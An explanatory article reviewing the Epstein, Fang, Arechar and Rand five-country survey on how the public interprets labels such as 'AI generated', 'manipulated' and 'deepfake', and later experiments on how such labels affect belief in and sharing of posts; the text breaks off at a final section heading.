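# How the Public Understands "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" Content Labels: The Five-Country Survey of Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand (2023)

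## Two purposes of a label on AI content

In 2023 Ziv Epstein, Mengying Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand asked more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China what they understood by terms that might be used to label AI content. Each respondent judged one of nine terms. Eastwood reported in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that respondents associated terms such as "AI generated" most closely with content made with AI, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with content that could mislead, whether or not it was made with AI. The right choice of term depends on the label's purpose. In 2023 the people who proposed labels had two purposes in mind but seldom distinguished between them.

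A visible content label is text or a graphic placed on or next to a picture, video or sound clip to tell viewers about what they are seeing or hearing. It differs from a hidden watermark or a file's metadata, which software reads and viewers mostly never see, though the popular press often called all three "watermarking". Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) set out the main framework for thinking about such labels in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) policy brief dated November 28, 2023. Two of its four authors, Epstein and Rand, had also worked on the survey. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledged that there was still little direct evidence on labels for AI media. They based their hopes for such labels on older research, which found that warnings on posts debunked by fact-checkers made people less likely to believe and share those posts.

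### The proposals of 2023

Lawmakers and companies were reacting to fakes that had reached very large audiences. An AI-generated photo of an explosion near the Pentagon went viral in May 2023 and caused a dip in the stock market, and millions of people saw deepfake images of Donald Trump being arrested. Senator John Curtis's office still cited both cases in *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, when he and two other senators proposed a labeling bill in 2026. According to *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of the images and other media in fact-checked claims, AI-generated images were extremely rare until 2023, then abruptly became more common around the time a picture of the pope in a puffy jacket spread online.

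In *Get helpful context with About this image*, Dunton (2023) announced two features for Google Search on May 10. One labeled images whose publishers, including Midjourney and Shutterstock, had marked the file as AI-generated. The other was a panel showing when Google had first indexed an image, where it may have first appeared and where else it had turned up. The panel could help people recognize an old photograph passed off as new, which the AI label would not flag because the photograph was not made with AI.

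In Congress, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced the *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* on June 5. It would have attached one fixed sentence to every output of a generative AI system: "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence." The bill had no exceptions for harmless content. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, lists its referral to a House subcommittee four days later as the last action. On July 27, Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced the *AI Labeling Act of 2023*, which called for a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure on AI-generated images, video, audio and text. It defined AI-generated content more narrowly, as content in which the use of AI "materially alters the meaning or significance" that a reasonable person would take from it. Axios (2023) quoted Schatz as saying that AI content needed labels "so that people are aware and aren't fooled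 or scammed". The label would therefore have described how the content was made, but Schatz's reason for requiring it was to prevent deception. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct.

Between the two bills, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined President Biden on July 21, 2023, to announce a set of voluntary commitments, according to The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023). The fifth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to develop ways for users to understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, using watermarks, provenance data (a record of a file's origin) or both. It did not require a visible label. It also left out content that people can readily tell apart from reality, and content designed to be recognizable as AI, such as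 the default voices of AI assistants. Those exceptions make more sense in a plan to stop people from being fooled than in one to tell the public how everything was made.

TikTok gave both reasons in *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content*, a post of September 19, 2023. In it, the company introduced a label that creators could add themselves and said it was starting to test an "AI-generated" label that it planned to eventually apply automatically. The creators' label would help them "showcase the innovations behind their content" and make it easier to follow an existing rule, which required users to disclose realistic AI-generated images, audio and video to prevent the spread of misleading content. TikTok credited Rand's research with helping to guide the design, and quoted Rand as saying that people across demographic groups widely understand "AI generated" as applying to content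 that AI generates. That finding supports using the term to disclose the use of AI, but it doesn't show that the label would keep anyone from being misled.

### Disclosing the process and preventing deception

Wittenberg and colleagues argued that a platform or legislature should settle its goal before designing a label. A process-based goal is to tell viewers how content was made, regardless of its possible effects on them. In principle, such a label belongs on everything made or edited with generative AI, whether a song, a campaign video or a scientific illustration. The other goal, which the brief calls "impact-based" and later work calls harm-based, is to make content less likely to deceive the people who see it. In principle, a label with this goal belongs on misleading content from any source.

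The two goals also call for different tests of success. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, pointed out that a process-based program might aim to inform viewers without changing what they share or comment on, whereas a program against AI misinformation would aim to reduce both belief and engagement. If an experiment finds that a label makes people share a post less, that is the intended result for a harm-based label but a side effect, and probably an unwelcome one, for a process-based label on a harmless post.

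Most calls for labels come from worries about misinformation, so a preference for process-based labels needs some defense. Wittenberg and colleagues offered three arguments for it in a footnote.

The philosophical argument is that openness about where content comes from may be worth having for its own sake, and many people seem to agree. Endorsing the 2026 bill, Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild said that readers deserve to know whether a human or a machine wrote what they are reading. Her concern is authorship, so it would apply even to a book with no false statements. The bill's labeling duty covers images, video and audio, so it would not reach most books. The argument for openness also supports labeling harmless AI content.

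The practical argument is that platforms may find it easier, and less contentious, to estimate how content was made than to decide whether it is true. This is plausible for a file that left an image generator with a secure record of its origin attached. It is weaker for other content, for reasons given in the brief itself. In 2023 many platforms relied on creators to declare their use of AI, and the people most likely to do harm are the least likely to declare it. Detection software produces probabilities and can miss new kinds of AI content. Secure provenance records work only if companies across the industry adopt them. "AI-generated" is also hard to define. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a study of European labeling rules, lists beauty filters, AI-generated captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps as cases that fit poorly into a plain division between "real" and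 "fake". Deciding whether a beauty filter makes a selfie "AI-generated" takes judgment, as does deciding whether a caption misleads.

The remaining argument for process-based labels is that they may be more credible to viewers who would resent a verdict on truth, because many Americans distrust fact-checkers. Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to say that fact-checkers favor one side. This argument depends on viewers seeing a note about process as neutral, and they may not. Respondents in the five-country survey said that process-based terms, too, would make them less confident that the events shown had taken place.

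The case for harm-based labels starts from the harms people fear. The brief mentions altered election outcomes, fraud and scams, and sexual images made of people without their consent. The first two do harm when somebody believes a falsehood, and a warning at the right moment could prevent that. (The sexual images fit less well. They can humiliate the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake, so a label of either kind would be a weak remedy.) If false belief is the problem, the tool that produced it matters less. Rand told Eastwood that much AI-generated content does not mislead and much misleading content does not come from AI, and that it is worth asking whether the concern is really about AI or about misleading content.

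A harm-based label requires someone to decide what is misleading, which is the kind of judgment that the practical and credibility arguments were meant to avoid. Large platforms did at least have systems for making such judgments in 2023, including professional fact-checkers, ratings by ordinary users and machine-learning classifiers, and the brief suggested combining AI detection with them.

### Four kinds of content

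Wittenberg and colleagues sorted content by whether its maker used AI and whether it is likely to mislead. This gives four combinations, shown here with an example of each from the brief.

| | Made with AI | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | A generated video of an event that never happened | A real video, spliced to present the footage out of context |
| **Not misleading** | Digital art generated from a text prompt | A photo with its brightness and contrast adjusted |

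When most people hear about the dangers of AI media, they picture the generated video of an invented event. It is the only combination that needs a label for both purposes. The adjusted photo doesn't need one for either purpose, and the other two combinations each need one for only one of the purposes.

The spliced video is a "cheapfake", a term Paris and Donovan coined in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society. A cheapfake is audio or video manipulated with cheap, accessible software or no software at all, while a deepfake is a video altered through machine learning to blend or generate human faces and bodies. A person can make a cheapfake by slowing footage down or speeding it up, by hiring a lookalike, or by relabeling a recording of one event as a recording of another. The relabeled recording itself may be untouched. The brief has a similar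 example, an image paired with a false caption, where inspecting the image alone would reveal nothing wrong.

The digital art presents the opposite difficulty, because an AI system made all of it but it deceives nobody about any event. The brief's companion example is a family photo from which an algorithm has removed strangers in the background. A process-based label on either would be accurate, but a warning would be out of place.

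Suppose a platform uses a single label to identify both what came from AI and what misleads. If it labels everything made with AI, the label appears on the generated video and the art but not on the spliced video. Viewers who take the label as a warning will distrust the art for no reason, and some may trust the spliced video more because other posts are labeled and it is not. If the platform labels everything misleading, the label appears on both videos, and viewers cannot tell that one consists of real footage while the other shows an event that never occurred. If it labels only misleading AI content, the label is more informative, but its absence means very little because an unlabeled post could still be a cheapfake or AI art. Better wording or detection would not change this, because a single label can divide posts into only two groups, and the questions of whether a post came from AI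 and whether it misleads divide them into four.

A platform that wants to answer both questions therefore needs more than one label. It could use separate labels for process and for harm. It could also follow Rand's suggestion to Eastwood and label misleading content differently depending on whether it comes from AI.

How much this matters in practice depends on how common cheapfakes and other non-AI deceptions are. *AMMeBa* found that images presented in a false context still outnumbered images with altered or fabricated content in late 2023, when its data end, even after the surge in AI images. *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) counted 1,361 fact-checking articles in June, of which 210, or 15 percent, dealt with disinformation created or manipulated using AI. That share was about four points higher than in May. Even a flawless "AI-generated"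 label would not have applied to the other 1,151 cases. These figures are rough guides, since fact-checkers choose what to examine and some of the 1,151 will have been written claims with no image or video to label. Still, a process-based label would miss most of what misleads people unless the figures undercount AI very badly.

Legislators have also tried keeping the process wording but narrowing the content it applies to. The definition in the 2023 Schatz–Kennedy bill would probably have exempted the family photo, because removing a few strangers hardly changes its meaning. It was harder to apply to a wholly generated image, which has no earlier meaning for the AI to alter. The *AI Labeling Act of 2026* covers AI use that "alters, adds, or removes" meaning, but only if a reasonable person would believe the content is not AI-generated. An obviously synthetic artwork would therefore need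 no label, but a photorealistic landscape could need one even if it misled nobody about any event, and the law would not cover the spliced video.

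## What the five-country survey asked and found

Viewers see only the few words on a label, however carefully a law defines the content that needs one. Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand studied which content people think those words describe. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, credit them with the first study of how people understand text labels for AI content.

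Rand was a professor of management science and of brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, where Fang was a graduate researcher. Epstein had finished a doctorate at MIT in 2023 and become a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. Arechar was a professor at the Center for Research and Teaching in Economics in Aguascalientes, Mexico. By late September 2023, the four had posted their paper, *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, on PsyArXiv, a site where psychologists share papers before peer review. Wittenberg and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in May 2025. The 2023 policy brief and Eastwood's article summarize the results without percentages.

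### The procedure

Respondents in the five countries answered in Chinese, English, Portuguese or Spanish, so those in India presumably read the questions in English, which most Indians do not speak.

Epstein and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of nine terms: "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool", "AI manipulated", "artificial", "synthetic", "deepfake", "manipulated", "not real" or "edited". The respondent then read descriptions of 20 types of content. According to Eastwood, respondents were asked whether the term applied to each type. Wittenberg and colleagues say respondents were asked how well the term fitted, which sounds more like a scale than a yes-or-no question.

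Because each person was randomly assigned a term, the nine groups should have been similar on average in age, education and other traits. If the people who got "synthetic" sorted the content differently from the people who got "edited", the wording is the likely reason. Giving each person only one term also kept people from comparing terms. Someone who sees "manipulated" and "AI manipulated" side by side will assume they differ and may invent a distinction.

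If the roughly 5,100 respondents were split evenly, each group had about 570 people, including about 110 from each country. Random samples of those sizes have margins of error of about 4 and 9 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Comparisons of terms across the whole sample should therefore be fairly precise, but within one country only large differences mean much.

The 20 descriptions varied in whether the content was made with AI and whether it was likely to mislead, which gives the four combinations in the table above. The brief gives two examples of each combination. They include an image in which an algorithm has swapped one person's face for another's (misleading, made with AI) and a picture that someone drew on a touchscreen and colored with software (not misleading, made without AI).

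The descriptions of the examples made with AI use the phrase "a computer algorithm" and never mention AI. If respondents saw the same wording, they could not just look for "AI" in the description and had to recognize that a system that turns text prompts into pictures is AI and that coloring software is not. This gives some support to Eastwood's conclusion that most people have a reasonable understanding of what "AI" means.

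The descriptions of the misleading examples revealed more. They mention events that never occurred, footage presented out of context and an inaccurate caption, so respondents did not have to detect the deception themselves. The face swap is an exception because its description does not mention an attempt to deceive, and many face swaps are jokes. The researchers judged it misleading, but some respondents may have disagreed.

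### How the answers reveal a term's meaning

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each row lists a different meaning people might attach to a term and the percentage who would then say the term applies to each kind of content.

| What people think the term means | AI, misleading | No AI, misleading | AI, not misleading | No AI, not misleading | AI gap | Misleading gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
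| Made with AI | 90 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Misleading | 85 | 75 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| Misleading and made with AI | 90 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Altered after it was first made | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The AI gap is the average for the two kinds of AI content minus the average for the two kinds without AI. For the "made with AI" meaning, that is 85 minus 15, or 70 points. The misleading gap is the average for misleading content minus the average for non-misleading content, which for the same meaning is 55 minus 45, or 10 points. A large AI gap with a small misleading gap means that people take the term to describe how content was made.

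The figures for misleading AI content (90, 85 and 90) barely distinguish the first three meanings. Researchers who asked only about AI-generated hoaxes might conclude that "AI generated" and "manipulated" mean the same thing to the public. It is more useful to ask about content that is misleading but made without AI, like the spliced video, or AI-generated but not misleading, like the digital art.

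A term can have two small gaps even if people don't find it confusing. In each pair of examples in the brief, one item has been edited and the other has not. The edited items are the face swap, the spliced video, the family photo with the strangers removed and the brightened photo. Someone who applied "edited" consistently would say yes only to the edited item in each pair, and both gaps would be zero.

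### Terms for AI and terms for deception

Respondents most consistently associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with AI content, whether or not it was misleading. They most consistently associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" did not closely match either category. Neither Wittenberg and colleagues nor Eastwood put "artificial" in any of these groups.

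Later papers have not always reported this correctly. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) names "manipulated" and "not real" as the most consistent terms for misleading information. This conflicts with the brief, which is the safer source because two of the survey's authors co-wrote it. "Not real" might also do badly because a spliced video can mislead people with real footage, while a hand-drawn fantasy scene is not real but doesn't mislead anyone.

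More surprisingly, people applied "deepfake" to deceptive content made without AI. In technical use a deepfake requires machine learning, so one might have expected them to reserve the word for content that is both misleading and made with AI, as in the third row of the invented table. If a platform labeled the spliced video a "deepfake", most people would understand the warning, but the label would be false under the technical definition. "Manipulated" has a milder version of the same problem when the content is an untouched photograph with a false caption. The survey can show that people understand a word as a warning, but a platform also has to consider whether the word accurately describes the post.

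"AI generated" and "generated with an AI tool" ended up in the same group, even though the longer phrase more readily implies that a human used the tool. This suggests that people apply the two phrases to much the same content, but it doesn't show how much of the work they think the AI did. The examples of AI content range from a video generated from scratch to a family photo with a few strangers removed, and a term that fits both doesn't distinguish between them. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, studied that question in journalism. They showed 32 people news articles with four kinds of disclosure about how a journalist and an AI system had shared the work, including timelines and a chatbot, and found that plain text was the least effective at explaining the division.

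### Adding "AI" to "manipulated"

"Manipulated" and "AI manipulated" ended up in different groups, although they differ only by the qualifier "AI". Eastwood quotes Epstein and colleagues as calling the differences "quite striking" and saying that the qualifier had "dramatically changed" which content people thought the term covered.

Adding "AI" to "manipulated" seems to have changed the word's meaning, not just narrowed it. AI-manipulated content should be a subset of manipulated content, so the qualifier should only have excluded deceptive content made without AI, such as the spliced video. Respondents did exclude that content, but they also associated "AI manipulated" with AI content that misleads nobody, which they did not consistently call "manipulated."

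Wittenberg and colleagues suggest this may happen because a mention of AI leads people to focus on whether an algorithm produced the content and ignore its other features. Another explanation fits the results about as well. "Manipulate" can mean to handle or alter something, or to influence someone by unfair means. "Manipulated" alone may suggest the unfair kind, while putting "AI" in front of it may push readers toward the technical sense. A comparison with a phrase such as "manipulated in Photoshop" would help separate the two explanations. If that phrase also didn't suggest deceit, the cause would be the mention of a tool, and AI would have no special role. None of the nine terms allows this comparison.

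Whatever the cause, this result makes it hard to write a short warning about deceptive AI content. People would probably read "AI manipulated" as little more than "AI generated", even though it seems to combine the process and the harm. Neither the brief nor Eastwood reports any term that people reserved for content that is both misleading and made with AI, so a label meant to convey both probably has to state each separately.

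### Differences between people and languages

Eastwood reported that the results were similar across age, gender, education, digital literacy and familiarity with AI. This is encouraging for labels, since a term that only experienced users understood would not help the people who most need it. But older and younger people can give the same average answers even if many individuals in both groups misread the term.

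Respondents in different countries mostly agreed too. The one clear exception was that respondents in China took "artificial" to mean made by a human rather than occurring in nature. In English, Portuguese and Spanish, the word suggested automation. The Chinese meaning fits the touchscreen drawing, so viewers in China could take a label meant to identify machine-made pictures to mean that a person made them.

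The discrepancy arose only when "artificial" appeared without "intelligence" after it. Wittenberg and colleagues infer that "artificial intelligence" is an internationally recognized term that may lose much of its meaning when broken into parts. This is plausible in Chinese, where the standard term for AI is *rengong zhineng*. *Rengong*, the part that corresponds to "artificial", combines the characters for "person" and "work". A Chinese reader can know what the whole term refers to and still read its first half literally.

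Rand concluded that labels need testing in each country before anyone uses them there. The result for "artificial" supports this, because a bilingual translator might well have approved the word. The surrounding words need testing too, since "artificial" failed in China but "artificial intelligence" did not.

### Confidence in the events shown

Respondents expected both kinds of label to lower their confidence that the events shown had taken place. At first this seems inconsistent with how they sorted the content, because they applied "AI generated" to harmless art and so evidently did not think it meant "misleading".

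The two answers are compatible. A photograph is a kind of record, and a generated image is not, so learning that an image came from AI removes a reason to believe the event happened, even if nobody meant to deceive. This is a problem when the event is real. If a local news site illustrated a report of an actual flood with a generated picture, an "AI generated" label would be accurate, but it might lead some readers to doubt the flood. Wittenberg and colleagues likewise warned that labeling all AI content would probably reduce belief in content that is accurate but AI-generated.

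This part of the survey is weaker evidence than the sorting task because respondents were predicting their own reactions to a label, which people often do poorly. Their answers give a plausible direction for the effect but little information about its size, which later experiments measured by putting labels on posts.

### From descriptions in 2023 to posts today

The comparison between terms is the survey's best evidence, because the survey assigned terms to participants at random. Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence because nationality can't be randomly assigned and a translated term has its own associations. A difference between Brazil and India could therefore come from the people or from the translation.

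The survey also reversed the task that viewers face on social media. Respondents read a description of the content and judged whether the term fitted, while viewers see the term and have to work out what the content is. A person can understand the term correctly and still take the label as a warning. For example, someone may agree that "AI generated" fits harmless art as well as it fits a hoax, but also believe that most AI images of politicians are hoaxes. If that person saw the label under a picture of a politician, they could reasonably conclude that the picture was probably a hoax. A real post also has a caption, an account name and a picture that may be very convincing, and the viewer may not notice the label.

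Public understanding of these labels may also have changed since 2023. Wittenberg and colleagues ran labeling experiments in the United States late that year, and noted that many people were then broadly unfamiliar with generative AI. They thought the public might distinguish more clearly between labels once the technology was more widely used and understood. The five-country survey gives a small reason to doubt that the change would be large, because people already familiar with AI in 2023 gave much the same answers as people who were not. But the respondents who knew about AI had learned about it before most of the public had a reason to care. Seeing AI images in ordinary feeds for several years could change what everyone takes "AI generated" to mean, including people who understood it well in 2023. Only a new survey could show whether that has happened.

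## What the labels do when they are put on posts

The five-country survey showed that people take "AI generated" and "manipulated" to describe different kinds of content. Platforms also need to know whether the choice of label changes what viewers believe and do. Experiments that put labels on posts suggest that the choice affects belief less than one might expect from the survey. It may affect sharing more, although the evidence on sharing is more limited.

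### Labels on misleading AI images

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in the United States in late 2023. They showed each participant one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post implied that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while being arrested in New York, and another implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. A randomly chosen group saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with a small banner below the image.

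Participants first rated their engagement intentions, meaning how likely they were to share, like, comment on or look further into the post. They then answered unrelated questions for a while before rating how much they believed the post's main claim. The delay makes the belief results more convincing, since a label would be of little use if its effect disappeared as soon as people stopped looking at the post.

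The October experiment had 3,223 participants, 14 images and four labels. The "AI-Generated" label said that the post contained media generated using artificial intelligence. The "Manipulated" label described media as "altered, manipulated, or fabricated". The "False" label mentioned a review by independent fact-checkers, and the "Artificial" label described artificial content that someone had edited or digitally altered.

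Every label reduced belief. The table gives the main results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread, so readers can compare studies that use different scales. A fall of 0.14 SD would move a typical participant from the middle of the unlabeled group to about its 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.34 SD to about its 37th. The confidence intervals show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

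| Experiment | Label | Fall in belief (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | "AI-Generated" | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| October 2023 | "False" | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| October 2023 | "Manipulated" | 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.37 |
| December 2023 | Misleading and digitally altered | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.38 |
| December 2023 | Misleading and AI-generated | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.44 |

In October, "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.13 SD more than "AI-Generated" did. This fits the survey, in which respondents associated "manipulated" with misleading content. But the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.24 SD, so the difference could be trivial or fairly large. The gap between "False" and "AI-Generated" was smaller, at 0.09 SD, and could be due to chance.

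The labels differed more clearly in their effect on sharing. "AI-Generated" lowered people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04 SD, with an interval from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08, and had no clear effect on liking, commenting or looking for more information. The other three labels, none of which mentioned AI, all reduced sharing, liking and information-seeking. Willingness to share fell by 0.15 SD across all four labels, so these three must have averaged a fall of roughly 0.19. They included "Artificial", which described how the content was made, so the reduction was not limited to labels that warned the content might mislead.

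One possible reason is that people share things they don't believe. A picture of Biden as a Buddhist may be just as funny to someone who knows AI made it, whereas "manipulated" suggests someone did something wrong. Wittenberg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Combining a process label with a warning

The October labels differed from one another in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which words mattered. For the December experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues recruited 4,356 new participants, used 29 images and built the labels from two optional parts. The first part described the image as either "edited or digitally altered" or "generated using artificial intelligence". The second part warned that the image "could mislead people". This 3 × 2 design gives six versions of each post: one without a label, three with a single message, and two with a hybrid label that both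 describes the process and warns of harm.

The hybrid label that mentioned AI reduced belief by 0.34 SD, the largest fall in either experiment, but its two messages, the AI message and the warning, showed no sign of strengthening each other. Based on the published averages, the AI message alone reduced belief by about 0.23 SD and the warning alone by about 0.21. If these effects had added up, the hybrid label would have reduced belief by 0.44 SD. The shortfall of 0.10 has an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, so the effects may have added up or overlapped, but any reinforcement was probably small. The overlap was clearer in participants' ratings of the credibility of the image itself, where the shortfall was 0.19 SD (0.05 to 0.33). This makes sense if a second reason to doubt a picture has less effect on people who already have one.

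A plain warning that an image could mislead people reduced belief no more than a plain statement that AI had generated it (the two separate effects were 0.23 and 0.21). Participants also rated the AI label as more helpful than the warning for judging whether the content was true, by 0.21 SD (0.10 to 0.31). The use of AI is a specific reason to doubt a photograph, while "could mislead people" is vague and gives no reason. Harm-based labels are evidently not interchangeable, and a weak one may have no advantage over "AI-generated".

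In December, the AI label again had no clear effect on sharing (a fall of 0.07 SD, with an interval from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.04), but it differed less from the other labels. The five labels together reduced willingness to share by 0.11 SD, which implies that the three containing the warning reduced it by an average of only about 0.13 SD. The evidence that "AI-generated" changes beliefs but not sharing therefore comes mostly from the October experiment, and from what people said they would do.

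Every image in both experiments was misleading, so disbelief was always the right response. The results therefore can't show whether the labels helped people recognize falsehoods or made them doubt anything with a label. Some participants also said they missed the banner at first, and more people would probably miss it in a busy feed.

### Real and AI images together

For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts in April 2025. Six contained news photographs of real events, and six contained images made or altered with AI, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. In two other groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried either an "AI-generated" or a "Misleading" label. To measure perceived authenticity, the study asked participants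 whether the event shown in each post had actually taken place.

Pawelczyk and colleagues chose "AI-generated" because the five-country survey suggested that the term informs people without immediately implying deception. The label still lowered perceived authenticity by 0.27 SD (0.13 to 0.42), about as much as "misleading" did (0.28 SD, 0.17 to 0.39). Each fall was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic). The Tyson image scored 0.39 without a label and about 0.25 with either one. An image of British police and imams scored only 0.11 without a label, so a label could not lower it much further.

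The label headed "Misleading" was a hybrid of a process-based and a harm-based label. It said that the post contained media generated with artificial intelligence and might be misleading, so both groups learned that AI had made the image. The experiment suggests that adding a warning to that information achieves little, but it doesn't show what a warning would do alone, or whether process-based and harm-based labels work equally well. The December experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues is better evidence on the effect of a warning alone because one of its labels contained nothing else.

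The fall for "AI-generated" in Germany was about twice as large as in the October experiment, but close to the 0.23 SD implied for December. The studies differed in country, year and procedure. Pawelczyk and colleagues told participants at the start that they would be judging whether events had occurred, and asked about each image without first distracting them. Their participants were also young (31 on average) and rated their own internet skills highly.

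Professional fact-checkers had checked the images, but the process label still may not have been accurate for all of them. One of the six showed Greta Thunberg with an offensive sign about Israel, made by changing a sign that had read "Free Palestine". Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledged that this might have been done with ordinary photo editing, which would make the image a cheapfake.

### Posts without a label

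Someone who notices that some images carry an AI label may infer that the others are real. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their study mainly to measure this implied authenticity effect. They found that people who had seen labels rated unlabeled images 0.019 higher on the 0-to-1 scale (0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the direct effect.

Whether this does harm depends on whether the unlabeled images are real. Greater confidence in real photographs is an improvement, because participants without labels doubted many events that did happen, giving the individual photographs average scores of only 0.53 to 0.74. Labels on other images raised the scores of real photographs by 0.024, which was statistically significant, and those of unlabeled AI images by 0.011, which was not. That is mildly reassuring, but the difference between the two increases was not significant either, and Pawelczyk and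 colleagues said that their study was too small to settle the question.

Suppose that a label lowers belief in an AI image by 0.09 and that each unlabeled AI image gains the full 0.019. By a rough calculation, average belief in AI images would then fall if labels covered more than about 17 percent of them. This assumes that the gain is the same at any coverage, which nobody has shown. In the experiment, labels covered half of the AI images.

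The calculation also leaves out cheapfakes, which would carry no AI label. The German study could not measure the effect on them because all its real photographs illustrated real events. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included them in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, also in April 2025. Each person saw 24 posts, split evenly between AI and human-made images and between true and false claims. People who saw AI labels in the course of the survey were worse at rejecting false claims that came with human-made images, such as a claim that someone had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl. Their judgments of true claims with human-made images did not change. In this study, then, the extra trust appeared only where it was undeserved. (The comparison combines a group that saw only correct labels with a group in which the researchers deliberately mislabeled a third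 of the images.)

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labeling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. But Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines in either of two experiments. The medium may explain the difference. People who learn that a photograph is real have a reason to believe that the event happened, but knowing that a person wrote a headline is little evidence that it is true.

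### Accurate content with a label

The same experiments on headlines provided early evidence that AI labels reduce belief in accurate content. In the first, in August and September 2023, Altay and Gilardi showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. Each story had one version written by a person and one by ChatGPT. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and the effects were similar for true and false headlines. The label also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that carried it by mistake. A "False" label on false headlines lowered ratings by 9.3 points, so people did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". As with the images, the effect on perceived accuracy was more reliable than the effect on sharing.

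To find out why, Altay and Gilardi ran the second experiment in March 2024 with about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They told some participants that "AI-generated" meant that AI had polished a journalist's article, others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label had no detectable effect with either of the first two definitions, but with the third it reduced ratings about as much as it did when participants received no definition. People who see only the label apparently assume full automation, a point that the five-country survey left open.

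Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that AI labels on images also made people less likely to believe accurate claims posted with those images. One such claim was that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the series *Wednesday*. People correctly rejected slightly more false claims when the AI image was labeled (84.9 percent) than when it was unlabeled (82.1 percent). Overall, though, participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when labels were present. The researchers had told them that the label identified images that AI might have generated, so the harm did not come from leaving the term unexplained. One weakness is that the researchers wrote the true captions themselves, because fact-checking sites offered too few accurate posts with AI images. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that labels reduced belief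 in true political news posts and willingness to share them.

These results fill a gap left by Wittenberg and colleagues, who tested only misleading images. AI labels work at least partly by making people trust any labeled post less, whether or not it is misleading.

### An experiment in which labels changed nothing

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found no such reduction. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, arguing for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by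 0.1 points compared with no label (an interval from −1.7 to 2.0), and it did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed that AI was the author, so participants had not ignored it.

Some of the disagreement with the other experiments comes from measuring different outcomes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, measured several outcomes in one experiment with a random sample of 3,861 British adults. They showed participants an article about universal basic income and told half of them that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about 4 percent of the scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. A reader can trust an article less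 and still find its argument appealing, or may have settled views that one article won't shift. The difference in outcomes can't explain all of the disagreement, because Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived accuracy either.

The wording may explain that. Calling the source an "expert AI model" also praises it, which could offset some of the distrust that "AI-generated" or "generated by ChatGPT" produces. The medium probably matters too. An AI label undermines a photograph's value as a record, but readers can judge a policy argument by its reasons, whoever wrote it. A headline gives them much less to judge, which may be why the label affected headlines but not these longer messages.

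Gallegos and colleagues may also have missed a small effect on policy support. They planned their sample to detect a difference of three points, and the falls in perceived accuracy for text were only a few points. Nearly a third of the participants who saw no label already thought that AI had written the message, which would have narrowed the difference between them and the participants who saw an AI label. No experiment here varied the medium, the outcome and the wording together, so their relative importance is unknown. The wording would be the easiest to test, by giving people the same message labelled as coming from "an AI model" or "an expert AI model".

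## The words that laws and platforms use

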